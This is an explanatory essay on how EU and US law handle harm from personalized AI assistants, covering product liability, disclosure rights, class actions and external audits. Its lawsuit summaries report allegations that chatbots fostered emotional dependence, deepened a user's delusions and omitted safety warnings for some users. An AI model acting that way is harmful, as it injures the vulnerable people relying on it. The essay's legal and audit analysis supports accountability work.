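A system can pass every test and still give many customers dangerous answers. If a provider tests 3,000 randomly chosen simulated customers and finds no dangerous answers, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate among such customers is below about 1 in 1,000. If a million customers each ask one question, a rate just under that limit would still produce almost 1,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that real customers resemble the simulated ones, which the critics doubt.

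The case for testing before sale is strong for an insurance system with 30 known factors, but much weaker for an assistant that writes its own notes about customers and uses them later, because nobody can list in advance what the notes will contain. The Act partly addresses this by requiring logs and continued monitoring, but only for high-risk systems. Most shopping assistants are not classified as high-risk, so the Act requires neither the tests nor the monitoring for many of the systems that are hardest to test in advance.

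## When is a personalized system a defective product?

A customer can claim compensation for an injury even if the company never had to test its assistant in advance. Suppose Ben puts his heater next to the bed, the bedding catches fire overnight, and he burns his hands putting it out. The assistant had warned Anna about this danger, but not Ben. Product liability law makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm it causes. Liability is usually strict, which means Ben doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. He does have to prove that the product was defective, which is difficult when it works well for nearly everyone else.

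### The EU's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service on or after December 9, 2026. The original text set the start date one day later, so neither law covered products launched on December 9. The EU corrected this in May 2026.

National laws must be in place by the same date, and many member states are late. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve other countries had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Germany passed its law in October, but that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. Other countries may have finished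 in the autumn. The delay matters because a customer generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a company. In a country without the new law, Ben would have to rely on the old one, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

An assistant launched in 2025 also stays under the old law, and lawyers have long disputed whether that law covers software. A substantial modification can bring the assistant under the new law. As under the AI Act, replacing the underlying model is more likely to count as a substantial modification than storing another note, especially if the new model creates dangers that the maker did not foresee in its original risk assessment.

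### What harm counts?

The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognized damage to psychological health
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and things the owner uses only for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Ben could therefore claim for his medical bills, lost wages and burned bed. Whether he could also claim for pain and suffering depends on national law. The EU directive's recitals describe psychological damage as a medically certified condition that affects a person's general health and could require treatment, so distress alone does not qualify. A chatbot that made a user's depression much worse could cause such damage, but one condescending reply almost certainly would not.

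Discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not create liability under the directive on their own. Ben cannot use it to recover the extra $15 he paid, or to complain that his ethnicity affected the price. This excludes much of the harm that personalization is likely to cause, because a worse offer or a weaker complaint letter usually costs people money without harming their health.

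### Is an answer a product?

Under the recitals, software is a product even if it runs in the cloud, but information is not, so the directive doesn't apply to the content of an e-book. The retailer could argue that Ben simply received incomplete information.

A 2021 ruling of the Court of Justice under the old law supports that argument. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly advised readers with rheumatic pain to apply grated horseradish for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The Court ruled that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

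Ben could reply that the newspaper printed the same sentence for everyone, whereas the assistant's software generated his answer when it ran. If the warning was lost because of a fault in how the assistant uses stored notes, that fault is in the software. The recitals recognize that software can cause damage "through its execution", and they name AI systems as products. Ben seems to have the better argument, because chatbots produce mostly words and would otherwise fall largely outside the directive. But the Court has not ruled on this.

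The answer is clearer if the assistant controls the heater. Suppose it learns that Ben likes a warm bedroom and turns the heater on while he sleeps. The software has acted, so nobody needs to decide whether its words are a product. The heater's manufacturer is liable for the assistant's defects too if it supplied or approved the assistant as part of the heater.

### The test of defect

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and the needs of the group it is intended for.

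Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning after launch affects the product. According to the recitals, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. The retailer therefore can't escape liability by arguing that Ben's own chats taught the assistant to leave out warnings. Printing "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window wouldn't be enough either, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

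Under the directive, if an update later restores the bedroom warning, the existence of this better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

### Who has to pay?

The directive treats an AI provider as a manufacturer. A company is also a manufacturer if it has a product made for it or sells one under its own name. A retailer with its own-brand assistant is therefore probably a manufacturer, and the developer of the underlying model is the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, Ben can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies have to divide the cost between themselves. Neither can exclude its liability toward him in its terms of use.

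The developer can avoid liability if it proves that the defect came from the design of the finished assistant or from the retailer's instructions, such as its system prompt. Ben would then have to claim from the retailer.

If the assistant openly belongs to another company and the retailer only passes it on, the retailer is at most a distributor. It is liable only if Ben cannot identify a responsible company in the EU and the retailer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month. Denmark plans to keep a stricter rule, under which distributors also have to show that they were not at fault. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, Ben can also claim from its importer or authorized representative.

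The directive can apply to an assistant even if it is free. It exempts open-source software that is not supplied commercially, but software that a company offers in exchange for personal data normally counts as commercial.

### What Ben can make the company disclose

Ben has to prove the defect, the damage and that the defect caused the damage, and most of the evidence is on the company's servers. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has. This could include its notes about him, the system prompt and the results of safety tests on similar users. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who attends a hearing. The company can ask for evidence too, so Ben may have to hand over private chats.

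Courts can also require a company to present its evidence in an understandable form, which could matter a great deal if the user profile is only a string of numbers. According to the recitals, the company may even have to create new documents by compiling what it has. A disclosure order cannot recover chats that nobody kept, however. The law firm Covington (2025) reports that Denmark's draft expressly permits orders to create new documents this way, while Finland's would limit orders to how the company presents existing evidence.

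The directive then lets the court presume some of what Ben has to prove:

| What the court finds | What it presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which could include parts of the AI Act | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | The product was defective |
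| The product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The last is probably the most useful to Ben, because he doesn't have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. He still has to show that a defect is likely. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden word the difficulty requirement less strictly, so the same evidence might be enough there but not elsewhere.

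Unlike a customer who alleges discrimination, Ben doesn't need to prove that the assistant treated him differently because of his profile. An assistant that omits an essential fire warning from 5 percent of its answers at random could also be defective. He may have more trouble proving causation, because the company could show that he had read the same warning in the heater's manual and ignored it.

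### What can the company say in its defense?

A manufacturer is normally not liable if the defect probably arose after it put the product on the market. This defense does not cover defects in software that the manufacturer still controls, including a missing safety update. A company that runs an assistant on its own servers controls it for as long as customers use it.

The company can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, not what the company knew. Germany and several other countries are keeping this defense, but Finland's draft does not include it.

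A court may reduce or reject Ben's claim if he was partly at fault. Putting a heater against a bed might count as fault, although companies must expect some carelessness. If the assistant left out the warning because Ben had once told it to skip the safety advice about a kettle, it would be harsh to blame him, since he could not have known how the system would store his remark. The company's liability to Ben stays the same even if another person's actions also contributed to the fire.

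An injured person has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's launch or after a substantial modification.

### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's carelessness had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

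The withdrawal leaves a gap for people whose losses the product directive excludes, such as someone who loses a loan because a scoring system was run carelessly. They have to rely on other laws, and if they sue for negligence, the rules of proof differ from country to country. The gap also affects people who want to sue a deployer that is not a manufacturer. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system.

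*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Her reply does not address their concern, because the Act's fines do not compensate anyone. But the withdrawn directive would have done little for Ben either, because its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and a shopping assistant is not one.

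### Product or service in the United States?

In the US, product liability is mostly state law, and the first dispute is often whether a chatbot is a product. Strict liability traditionally applies to physical goods, while someone harmed by a service usually has to prove negligence. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after consulting an encyclopedia. It held that the ideas in a book are not a product.

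*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this rule on a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who lived in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Character Technologies argued that the app was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech.

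In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She declined to hold at that stage that the app's output was protected speech. She also let a claim against Google continue on the theory that it had supplied a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning and no jury decided whether the app was defective.

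Her distinction is hard to apply to personalization. A memory that stores a user's moods is a design feature, but the harm comes through the text the system then generates. Ben's lawyer would call the missing warning a fault in the memory, while the retailer's lawyer would call it a fault in the text.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the same question in California. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make users emotionally dependent, partly through its memory, and that the company's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. In November 2025, OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he was already at risk, and that he had broken its terms of use. Those terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred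 anyone from evading its safeguards.

Under California law, misuse is a defense only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A teenager using a chatbot without permission is easy to foresee. OpenAI's point about the referrals is stronger, but a product that gives good advice 100 times can still be dangerous the next time.

Many similar suits are pending. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) discusses five new private cases, separate from the consumer suits by state attorneys general. *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* (KQED, 2026) reports that the families do not yet know whether the law can hold the company responsible.

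### The American tests of defect

Once a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, a plaintiff can use up to three tests, depending on the state:

- **Consumer expectations:** the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
- **Risk-utility:** the dangers of the design outweighed its benefits, usually because a reasonable alternative would have been safer.
- **Failure to warn:** the maker did not give a reasonable warning about a danger it knew of or should have known of.

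California allows plaintiffs to use either design test. Under its risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Courts may prefer this test for complicated products, and few people have definite expectations about how a chatbot's memory should work.

In many other states, the plaintiff has to identify a safer alternative, which personalization can make easier. Anna's answer contained the warning, so the retailer would struggle to argue that a safer answer was technically impossible. It could still argue that guaranteeing a safer answer would make the assistant worse for other people.

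### Safe on average, dangerous for 10,000 people

Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, and 10,000 of them share a profile that makes it leave out safety warnings. The missing warnings lead to injuries for 1% of this group, or 100 people. The risk of injury is 1 in 10,000 across all users but 1 in 100 within the group, and the assistant is safe for the other 990,000.

The company would ask the court to use the overall rate. In the EU, it could cite the recital that defines safety by what the public at large may expect, rather than any particular person. But the recital settles only whose expectations count and leaves open which users to include in the average. The public may well expect an assistant not to expose one group of users to 100 times the average risk. The directive also refers to the needs of the intended users, which helps the group because an assistant for the general public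 is intended for them too.

Under the American risk-utility test, the choice of rate matters less, because 100 people are hurt either way. Suppose their injuries cost $20,000 each, or $2 million in total, and an extra safety check costing $3 per user would prevent them all. Running the check for everyone would cost $3 million, more than the injuries. Running it only for the 10,000 would cost $30,000, so the same data that create the danger can also help prevent it cheaply by identifying which users need the check.

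The comparison is fair only if the company could have identified the group beforehand. After an accident, a lawyer can always define a group narrowly enough to produce a shocking injury rate. If the group is just the 100 people who were injured, the rate is 100 percent. A sensible rule would count only groups that the company could have found from data it already held or from tests it should have run.

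Such tests have to target users with the dangerous profile. Simulating 3,000 randomly chosen users would give the company only about a 26 percent chance of seeing at least one injury, while simulating 300 users with the dangerous profile would give it about a 95 percent chance. A company that tests only the average user may therefore find nothing wrong and sincerely believe its product is safe.

### How the law treats rare allergies

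Courts have dealt with a similar problem in products that are harmless to most people but make a few seriously ill. Under the usual American rule, a maker has to warn about an ingredient if a substantial number of people are allergic to it. That number is not fixed, and it is lower when the reaction is more severe. A maker generally does not have to warn about a reaction unique to one customer.

Even a very small risk can require a warning. In 1968, a federal appeals court considered the case of a 39-year-old man who was paralyzed after taking a polio vaccine. The risk was less than one in a million, but the court held that the manufacturer had to make sure people were warned, because the possible harm was grave and adults could reasonably decide not to take the vaccine. A risk of 1 in 10,000 is more than 100 times as high, so if the injuries are serious burns, the company would have trouble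 arguing that the risk is too small to mention.

The allergy comparison also has a limit that works against the company. A food manufacturer doesn't know which shoppers are allergic to nuts, but many of those shoppers do, and a label lets them protect themselves. With a personalized assistant, the company holds the user's profile, and the user doesn't know that the profile is dangerous. A notice that the assistant "may omit warnings for some users" would be almost useless, because nobody could tell whether it applied to them.

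Some American states require sellers to warn customers about dangers discovered after a sale. The duty depends partly on whether the seller can identify the people at risk and reach them. A company that manages its users' accounts and communicates with those users every day can usually do both.

### Does holding the profile mean foreseeing the harm?

A company can hold information about a user without understanding the danger. The retailer's database might contain the note "never wants safety warnings" without anyone having read it or connected it with fires. OpenAI makes a related argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, contending that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

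That argument is weaker when the person at risk is the user and has told the chatbot about the problem. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who had shared intense delusions with ChatGPT and says it drove him deeper into them. It is even harder to call the harm unforeseeable if the company's software has also classified the messages as dangerous, as the Raines allege.

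A company may also know that a vulnerable group exists without knowing who belongs to it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI could not have predicted what would happen to each person, but it could foresee that some would be in danger and test how ChatGPT responded to them.

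If courts treated every stored fact as proof that a company foresaw the harm, companies might monitor private conversations more closely or avoid analyzing their data. It would be better to judge a company by what a reasonable company would have learned from the information it already used to personalize its answers. If the assistant relies on a note about Ben to decide whether to warn him, the company should check what happens to users with similar notes.

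Foresight matters less under the EU directive, because liability does not depend on carelessness. A company that could have found the pattern in its own injury reports would also struggle to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect. If one of the 100 victims proves a defect, the others may benefit, because under the directive's recitals a court can find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. All 100 used the same version of the software, but the company could reply that each had a different profile and so, in effect, a different product.

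## How can a customer prove different treatment, and can customers sue together?

So far, Ben has known what Anna paid and what the assistant told her. A real customer would usually see only his own price and answer, so he might never suspect a problem. Even if he did, the company would hold nearly all the evidence.

Several laws entitle customers to information, but mostly about themselves:

| Right | When it applies | Does it show how others were treated? |
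|---|---|---|
| EU: copy of personal data | Whenever a company holds data about the person | No |
| EU: explanation under data protection law | Fully automated decisions with significant effects | Indirectly, if the company explains what different data would have changed |
| EU: explanation under the AI Act | Significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems | No |
| US: reasons for refusing credit | A lender turns down an application | No |
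| US: notice of worse credit terms | A credit report leads to materially worse terms | Only in general terms |

### What can Ben ask for in the EU?

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Ben can ask the retailer for a copy of his personal data, normally free and within a month. The copy should include his chats, his purchases and the assistant's notes about him, including traits it inferred. He might find the note "never wants safety warnings" there. He probably would not get the retailer's general system prompt, because it isn't about him.

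The GDPR also requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An extra $15 for a heater is unlikely to count as a significant effect. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities give the example of prices so high that they effectively bar someone from a product or service. This right to information is more useful for loans, insurance and phone contracts, and the two leading rulings of the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) concern credit scores.

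SCHUFA, a German company, predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender turned down a woman because of negative information from SCHUFA, she asked the company for her data. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders made the actual decisions. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) holds that a score is itself a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender generally couldn't.

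The same reasoning could apply to a provider whose risk or pricing model effectively decides for the businesses that use it. But a supplier that only processes data on a retailer's instructions usually doesn't have to answer the retailer's customers. Ben would have to ask the retailer, which should make sure its contract with the supplier gives it the information it needs.

The second ruling deals with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought she needed the scoring formula and the values assigned to her. To let her check them, the expert also wanted a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before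 and after hers.

That list would have shown her how the company scored other people, but the Court did not require it. Under the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a company must explain concisely and intelligibly which data it used and what procedure and principles it actually applied. It must do this even if its system is complicated, and providing only a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result.

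Such an explanation could show Ben how the retailer treats customers with a different history, without showing him anyone's file. For example, the retailer might tell him that he would have paid $80 without his record of buying expensive kettles. But he would have to trust the explanation, and Dun & Bradstreet's apparently contradictory answers give him good reason to doubt it.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. An official could therefore compare Ben's price with Anna's even if Ben never saw hers. Austria generally excluded trade secrets from the right, but a country may not exclude them altogether. Getting an explanation can take years. An Austrian court ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019, and the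 customer was still trying to enforce that decision when the CJEU ruled in February 2025.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply even when an employee made the final decision. The decision must significantly affect the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A life insurance premium could qualify, but the price of a heater could not. The right will probably have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

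### Would the EU's data package narrow these rights?

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. One change would let companies refuse access requests that people make "for purposes other than the protection of their data", or charge for them. The company would have to show that a request was abusive, but only to a "reasonable level", according to Mondaq.

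This matters because Ben may want his data to sue. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a patient could get a free copy of his dental records even though he wanted to use them against his dentist. In 2021, an Amsterdam court rejected Uber's argument that drivers were abusing the right of access by working with their union to collect evidence about their employment status. The Commission's wording would help companies argue against such requests.

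A June 2026 draft in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) seems to focus on people with an abusive intention, such as those who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Ben's request would be safer under that wording.

The Commission also wanted to specify that data about a person are not personal data for a company that cannot identify that person. A pricing supplier that knew Ben only as a customer number might then have owed him nothing. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the Council decided to keep the existing definition.

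A third proposed change concerns the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, which currently prohibits them with some exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would instead permit them under certain conditions. The change would make automated decisions easier to justify, but it would not repeal the right to an explanation, which is in a different article. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the Council's first compromise appeared to drop the change.

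The Council of the EU agreed on its position on October 21, 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that the Parliament expects to settle its position in February and that negotiations will follow. Until a new law takes effect, Ben keeps his present rights.

### Reasons and notices in the United States

US federal law gives customers no general right to an explanation, but it does give them one for credit. A lender that turns down an application must notify the applicant, usually within 30 days, and either give the main reasons or explain how to request them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, and the regulation makes no exception for complicated models. A typical reason is too much debt, but the applicant doesn't learn whether the lender approved someone else with just as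 much.

A lender may instead approve the loan but use a credit report to set materially worse terms than many of its customers get. It must then usually send the customer a notice that the terms may be less favorable than those for people with better credit histories. Lenders can avoid sending the notice by giving all applicants their credit scores and showing how those scores compare with other people's.

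Insurers have a similar duty when a credit report increases someone's premium. In 2007, the US Supreme Court decided that the premium should be compared with what the insurer would have charged if it had ignored the credit report, not with the premium for someone with excellent credit. The same baseline would suit personalized systems that have no standard answer. A court could compare what Ben paid with what he would have paid if the retailer had ignored his profile.

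For other products, Ben would have to rely on state privacy law. Around 20 states let residents obtain their personal data from many businesses. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks these rights likely cover what a chatbot's operator stores about a user, including memories and information in system prompts. Minnesota also lets people ask for the reason when profiling leads to a significant decision, such as one about a loan or housing. If feasible, the company must explain what the person could have done to get a different result.

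### When a court can count silence against the company

EU discrimination law makes it easier for a customer to prove discrimination. If Ben presents facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer has to prove that it did not discriminate. Two employment rulings show how this could work when only the company knows how it treats others.

In 1989, the CJEU ruled on a case about a Danish employer whose workers could not tell how it calculated their pay. It held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of workers, the employer had to prove that its pay system was not discriminatory. In 2012, it ruled that a rejected job applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to provide any information may count against it in court.

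The same approach could apply to a secret pricing program. Ben would still need some evidence of a pattern, and his own $95 receipt would not be enough.

### What evidence should Ben keep?

Ben should save the conversation, the price and the time as soon as he suspects a problem. He should also copy what the assistant has stored about him, because the system may rewrite it. If he deletes an embarrassing note, he may lose the best explanation of why he didn't get a warning.

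Asking the question again is a poor substitute for a saved reply. The company may have changed the model or its instructions, and Ben's profile will have changed too. Once he has told the assistant about the fire, it will probably warn him about bedding every time. Even if nothing has changed, he could be misled by chance. If the assistant gives the warning 60 percent of the time and he asks five times, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least four replies will include it. He may then wrongly conclude that the first omission was a rare slip. Asking the assistant why it left out the warning isn't much use either, because a language model can make up a plausible reason.

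Companies also delete data, often for good privacy reasons. An EU customer who needs personal data for a legal claim can require a company to keep it when the company no longer needs it. In the US, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, so an early letter from Ben's lawyer could help. If the company still loses electronic evidence, a federal court can generally presume that the evidence was unfavorable to the company only if the company meant to deprive Ben of it.

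A court's order to preserve evidence can be broad. In May 2025, a judge in a copyright case between OpenAI and several publishers ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September. The same judge later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

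This is encouraging for customers because a court can make other users' answers available without naming the users. But most of those users had nothing to do with the case and had reason to expect privacy. Removing names may not protect that privacy when people have described their health, work and families in a chat. A case like Ben's would usually need far fewer conversations, chosen because they involved the same product or the same kind of stored note.

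### Can one lawsuit cover many different conversations?

A federal lawsuit costs about $400 to file, so nobody would sue to recover $15. If the retailer overcharged 200,000 customers $15 each, their combined claim would be worth $3 million. A US class action lets a few people sue for everyone in the same position. Their claims must have at least one question in common, and in most claims for money, the common questions must outweigh the individual ones.

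In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue the company together for sex discrimination. Local managers had decided most pay and promotions at their own discretion. The Court found nothing linking those decisions that would answer the question "why was I disfavored" for all the women at once.

Companies that use personalized systems can similarly argue that each customer had a different history, asked a different question and got a different answer, and that some would have bought the heater anyway. In the Mobley case, Workday relies on differences in how employers configured its software.

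Ben's lawyer could reply that Walmart's managers each used their own judgment, whereas a pricing program applies one method to everyone. Whether that method unlawfully uses customers' data is a single question, even if the resulting prices differ. This argument is strong in pricing cases because an expert could rerun the program without the disputed data and calculate what each customer overpaid.

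The case for letting customers sue together is weaker when the complaint is about advice. A court may be able to decide for everyone whether a memory feature wrongly turns one remark into a permanent instruction, but it would still have to determine which customers missed a warning as a result and whether the warning would have made a difference. A narrower class would have a better chance, such as customers who asked about the same heater when the assistant had stored the same kind of note about them.

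The choice of defendant also affects whether customers can sue together. The retailer's customers share one system prompt and one pricing program. A class action against the model's provider could include customers of many retailers, but the provider would point out that each retailer had set up its assistant differently.

Personalized pricing raises another difficulty because it lowers the price for some customers. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that every class member needs a concrete injury to recover damages. In that case, the credit bureau TransUnion had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals, but only the 1,853 whose reports it had sent to other businesses could claim damages for the false flags. By the same logic, a customer who got a discount would have trouble claiming damages for a pricing program that overcharged Ben.

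The UK Supreme Court reached a similar result that year. Richard Lloyd sued Google on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users over secret tracking, and proposed the same payment for each user without examining individual cases. The court rejected this approach because Google might have tracked one user extensively and another hardly at all.

### Arbitration

Many American customers can't raise these questions in court, because company terms often require them to take disputes to a private arbitrator, one at a time. In 2011, the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against a couple who objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than court, but it works poorly for hidden differences in treatment, because each customer usually sees only their own case and the next may have to start again without the evidence from earlier ones.

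Customers sometimes respond by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, and the company may then owe a fee for each. Amazon dropped its arbitration requirement in 2021 after facing about 75,000 claims over Alexa recordings. To do this, customers need a law firm willing to find and sign up thousands of people. In the EU, courts can strike out many compulsory arbitration clauses as unfair to consumers.

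### Consumer groups and regulators

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved bodies such as consumer organizations sue on behalf of many consumers. These bodies can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. Differences between customers therefore matter much less when a body seeks only to ban a pricing rule than when it seeks compensation.

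An organization can also claim refunds or compensation, but each country decides how similar the individual claims must be and whether consumers have to sign up. Once the organization has presented the evidence reasonably available to it, a court can order the company to disclose more. The directive covers breaches of the GDPR, the AI Act and the main consumer laws, among others, but not breaches of the EU's directives on race and sex discrimination. An organization may therefore have to frame a discriminatory price as a breach of one of the laws the directive covers.

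Regulators can act without a class action. An EU data protection authority can demand all the personal data it needs for an investigation, including both Anna's and Ben's. American agencies can also demand company records, and a customer's arbitration agreement does not bind them.

But an agency can choose not to act, and even a successful case may not compensate Ben. In 2021, the Supreme Court ended the FTC's main way of getting money back for consumers directly through federal court. The FTC has other ways to obtain refunds, but they are slower or cover fewer violations. A state attorney general may be able to recover more, depending on state law.

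## How can outsiders audit outputs that no two users share?

If no regulator investigates, researchers, journalists and consumer groups can still test the retailer's assistant from outside. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as an independent, evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards set in advance. But the assistant has no single output to inspect. A new account shows only how it treats people with no history, and a tester's own account is one more profile that may not resemble Anna's or Ben's.

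Offline evaluation usually sends questions to a model through its API, the connection that software developers use, rather than through the product that customers use. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven systems answered the same standard test questions through the API and through their chat apps. Even with memory and other personalization switched off, the chat apps scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests did not close the gap. The researchers couldn't confirm that each app ran exactly the same model as the API, so a difference in models may explain part of the gap.

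### Paired requests and sock puppets

The simplest method is to send two requests that differ in only one cue about the user. A tester could ask whether a heater is safe for a small bedroom, once after "My name is Emily" and once after "My name is Lakisha". Researchers have long tested employers this way, by sending matching job applications under different names. If the tester sends many pairs in random order and the answers differ consistently, the name is the likely cause. But the test covers only that cue, and a real user profile contains many others.

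Testers can give a sock puppet account a chat history as well as a name. When Wang and colleagues gave sock puppets a stranger's chats, the answers varied less than those from real accounts, even when the chats were chosen for their relevance to the question. Testers who rely on borrowed chats may therefore underestimate how much answers vary between real accounts.

A sock puppet on a live platform has to click on things as well as display a profile. If a tester changes both an account's age and its clicks, she can't tell which one the platform responded to. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, separated the two effects on the social network X. They invented 14 characters and ran 80 accounts for each during the 24 days from the 2024 US election. An AI model chose what each account liked and followed,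 using the same character description for all 80. Twenty accounts displayed the character's original details, and three other groups of 20 displayed a different age, gender or location.

Across all characters, the displayed details had little effect on what X recommended. Two of 18 estimates were significant at the usual 5 percent level, and neither remained so after correction for the number of tests. For individual characters, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Further tests suggested that the same change affected characters differently, so an average could hide the effects. Nobody can say which of the 26 effects are real, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory.

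The same design would suit the retailer's assistant. A tester could give 20 accounts a record of expensive purchases and 20 others a record of cheap ones, then ask the assistant about the heater from each account.

### Real users, donated chats and interviews

Auditors can ask real users to paste set prompts into their own accounts, as Wang and colleagues did. This tests the actual product with real histories, but the auditor can't change one fact about a person and leave the rest alone. If one group gets fewer warnings, the reason could be their ethnicity, how they write or what they asked last week. Participants also get tired, and Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 prompts because people in the pilot tests dropped out of longer surveys. Each prompt may also leave a trace in the participant's account and affect later answers.

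Customers can also donate past chats, as 80 people did for the study of ChatGPT's memory entries described earlier. These chats may reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But they don't show what the same customer would have received with a different profile, and donors may not be typical customers.

Donated chats are also hard to grade in bulk. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) tested personalization on 550 human conversations. People judged the personalized replies no better than generic ones, while AI judges rated them highly, according to Language Interaction Lab's summary of the research, *Who Is Personalization Actually For?* (2026). An auditor who uses an AI model to grade thousands of chats should therefore have people check a sample.

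Interviews can reveal what a reply meant to the person who received it. Cha argued for user-centered audits at a workshop at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers. Balepur's interviews support that argument because they uncovered flaws that automated tests had missed. The main weakness is that users can't report what they don't notice, such as a missing warning.

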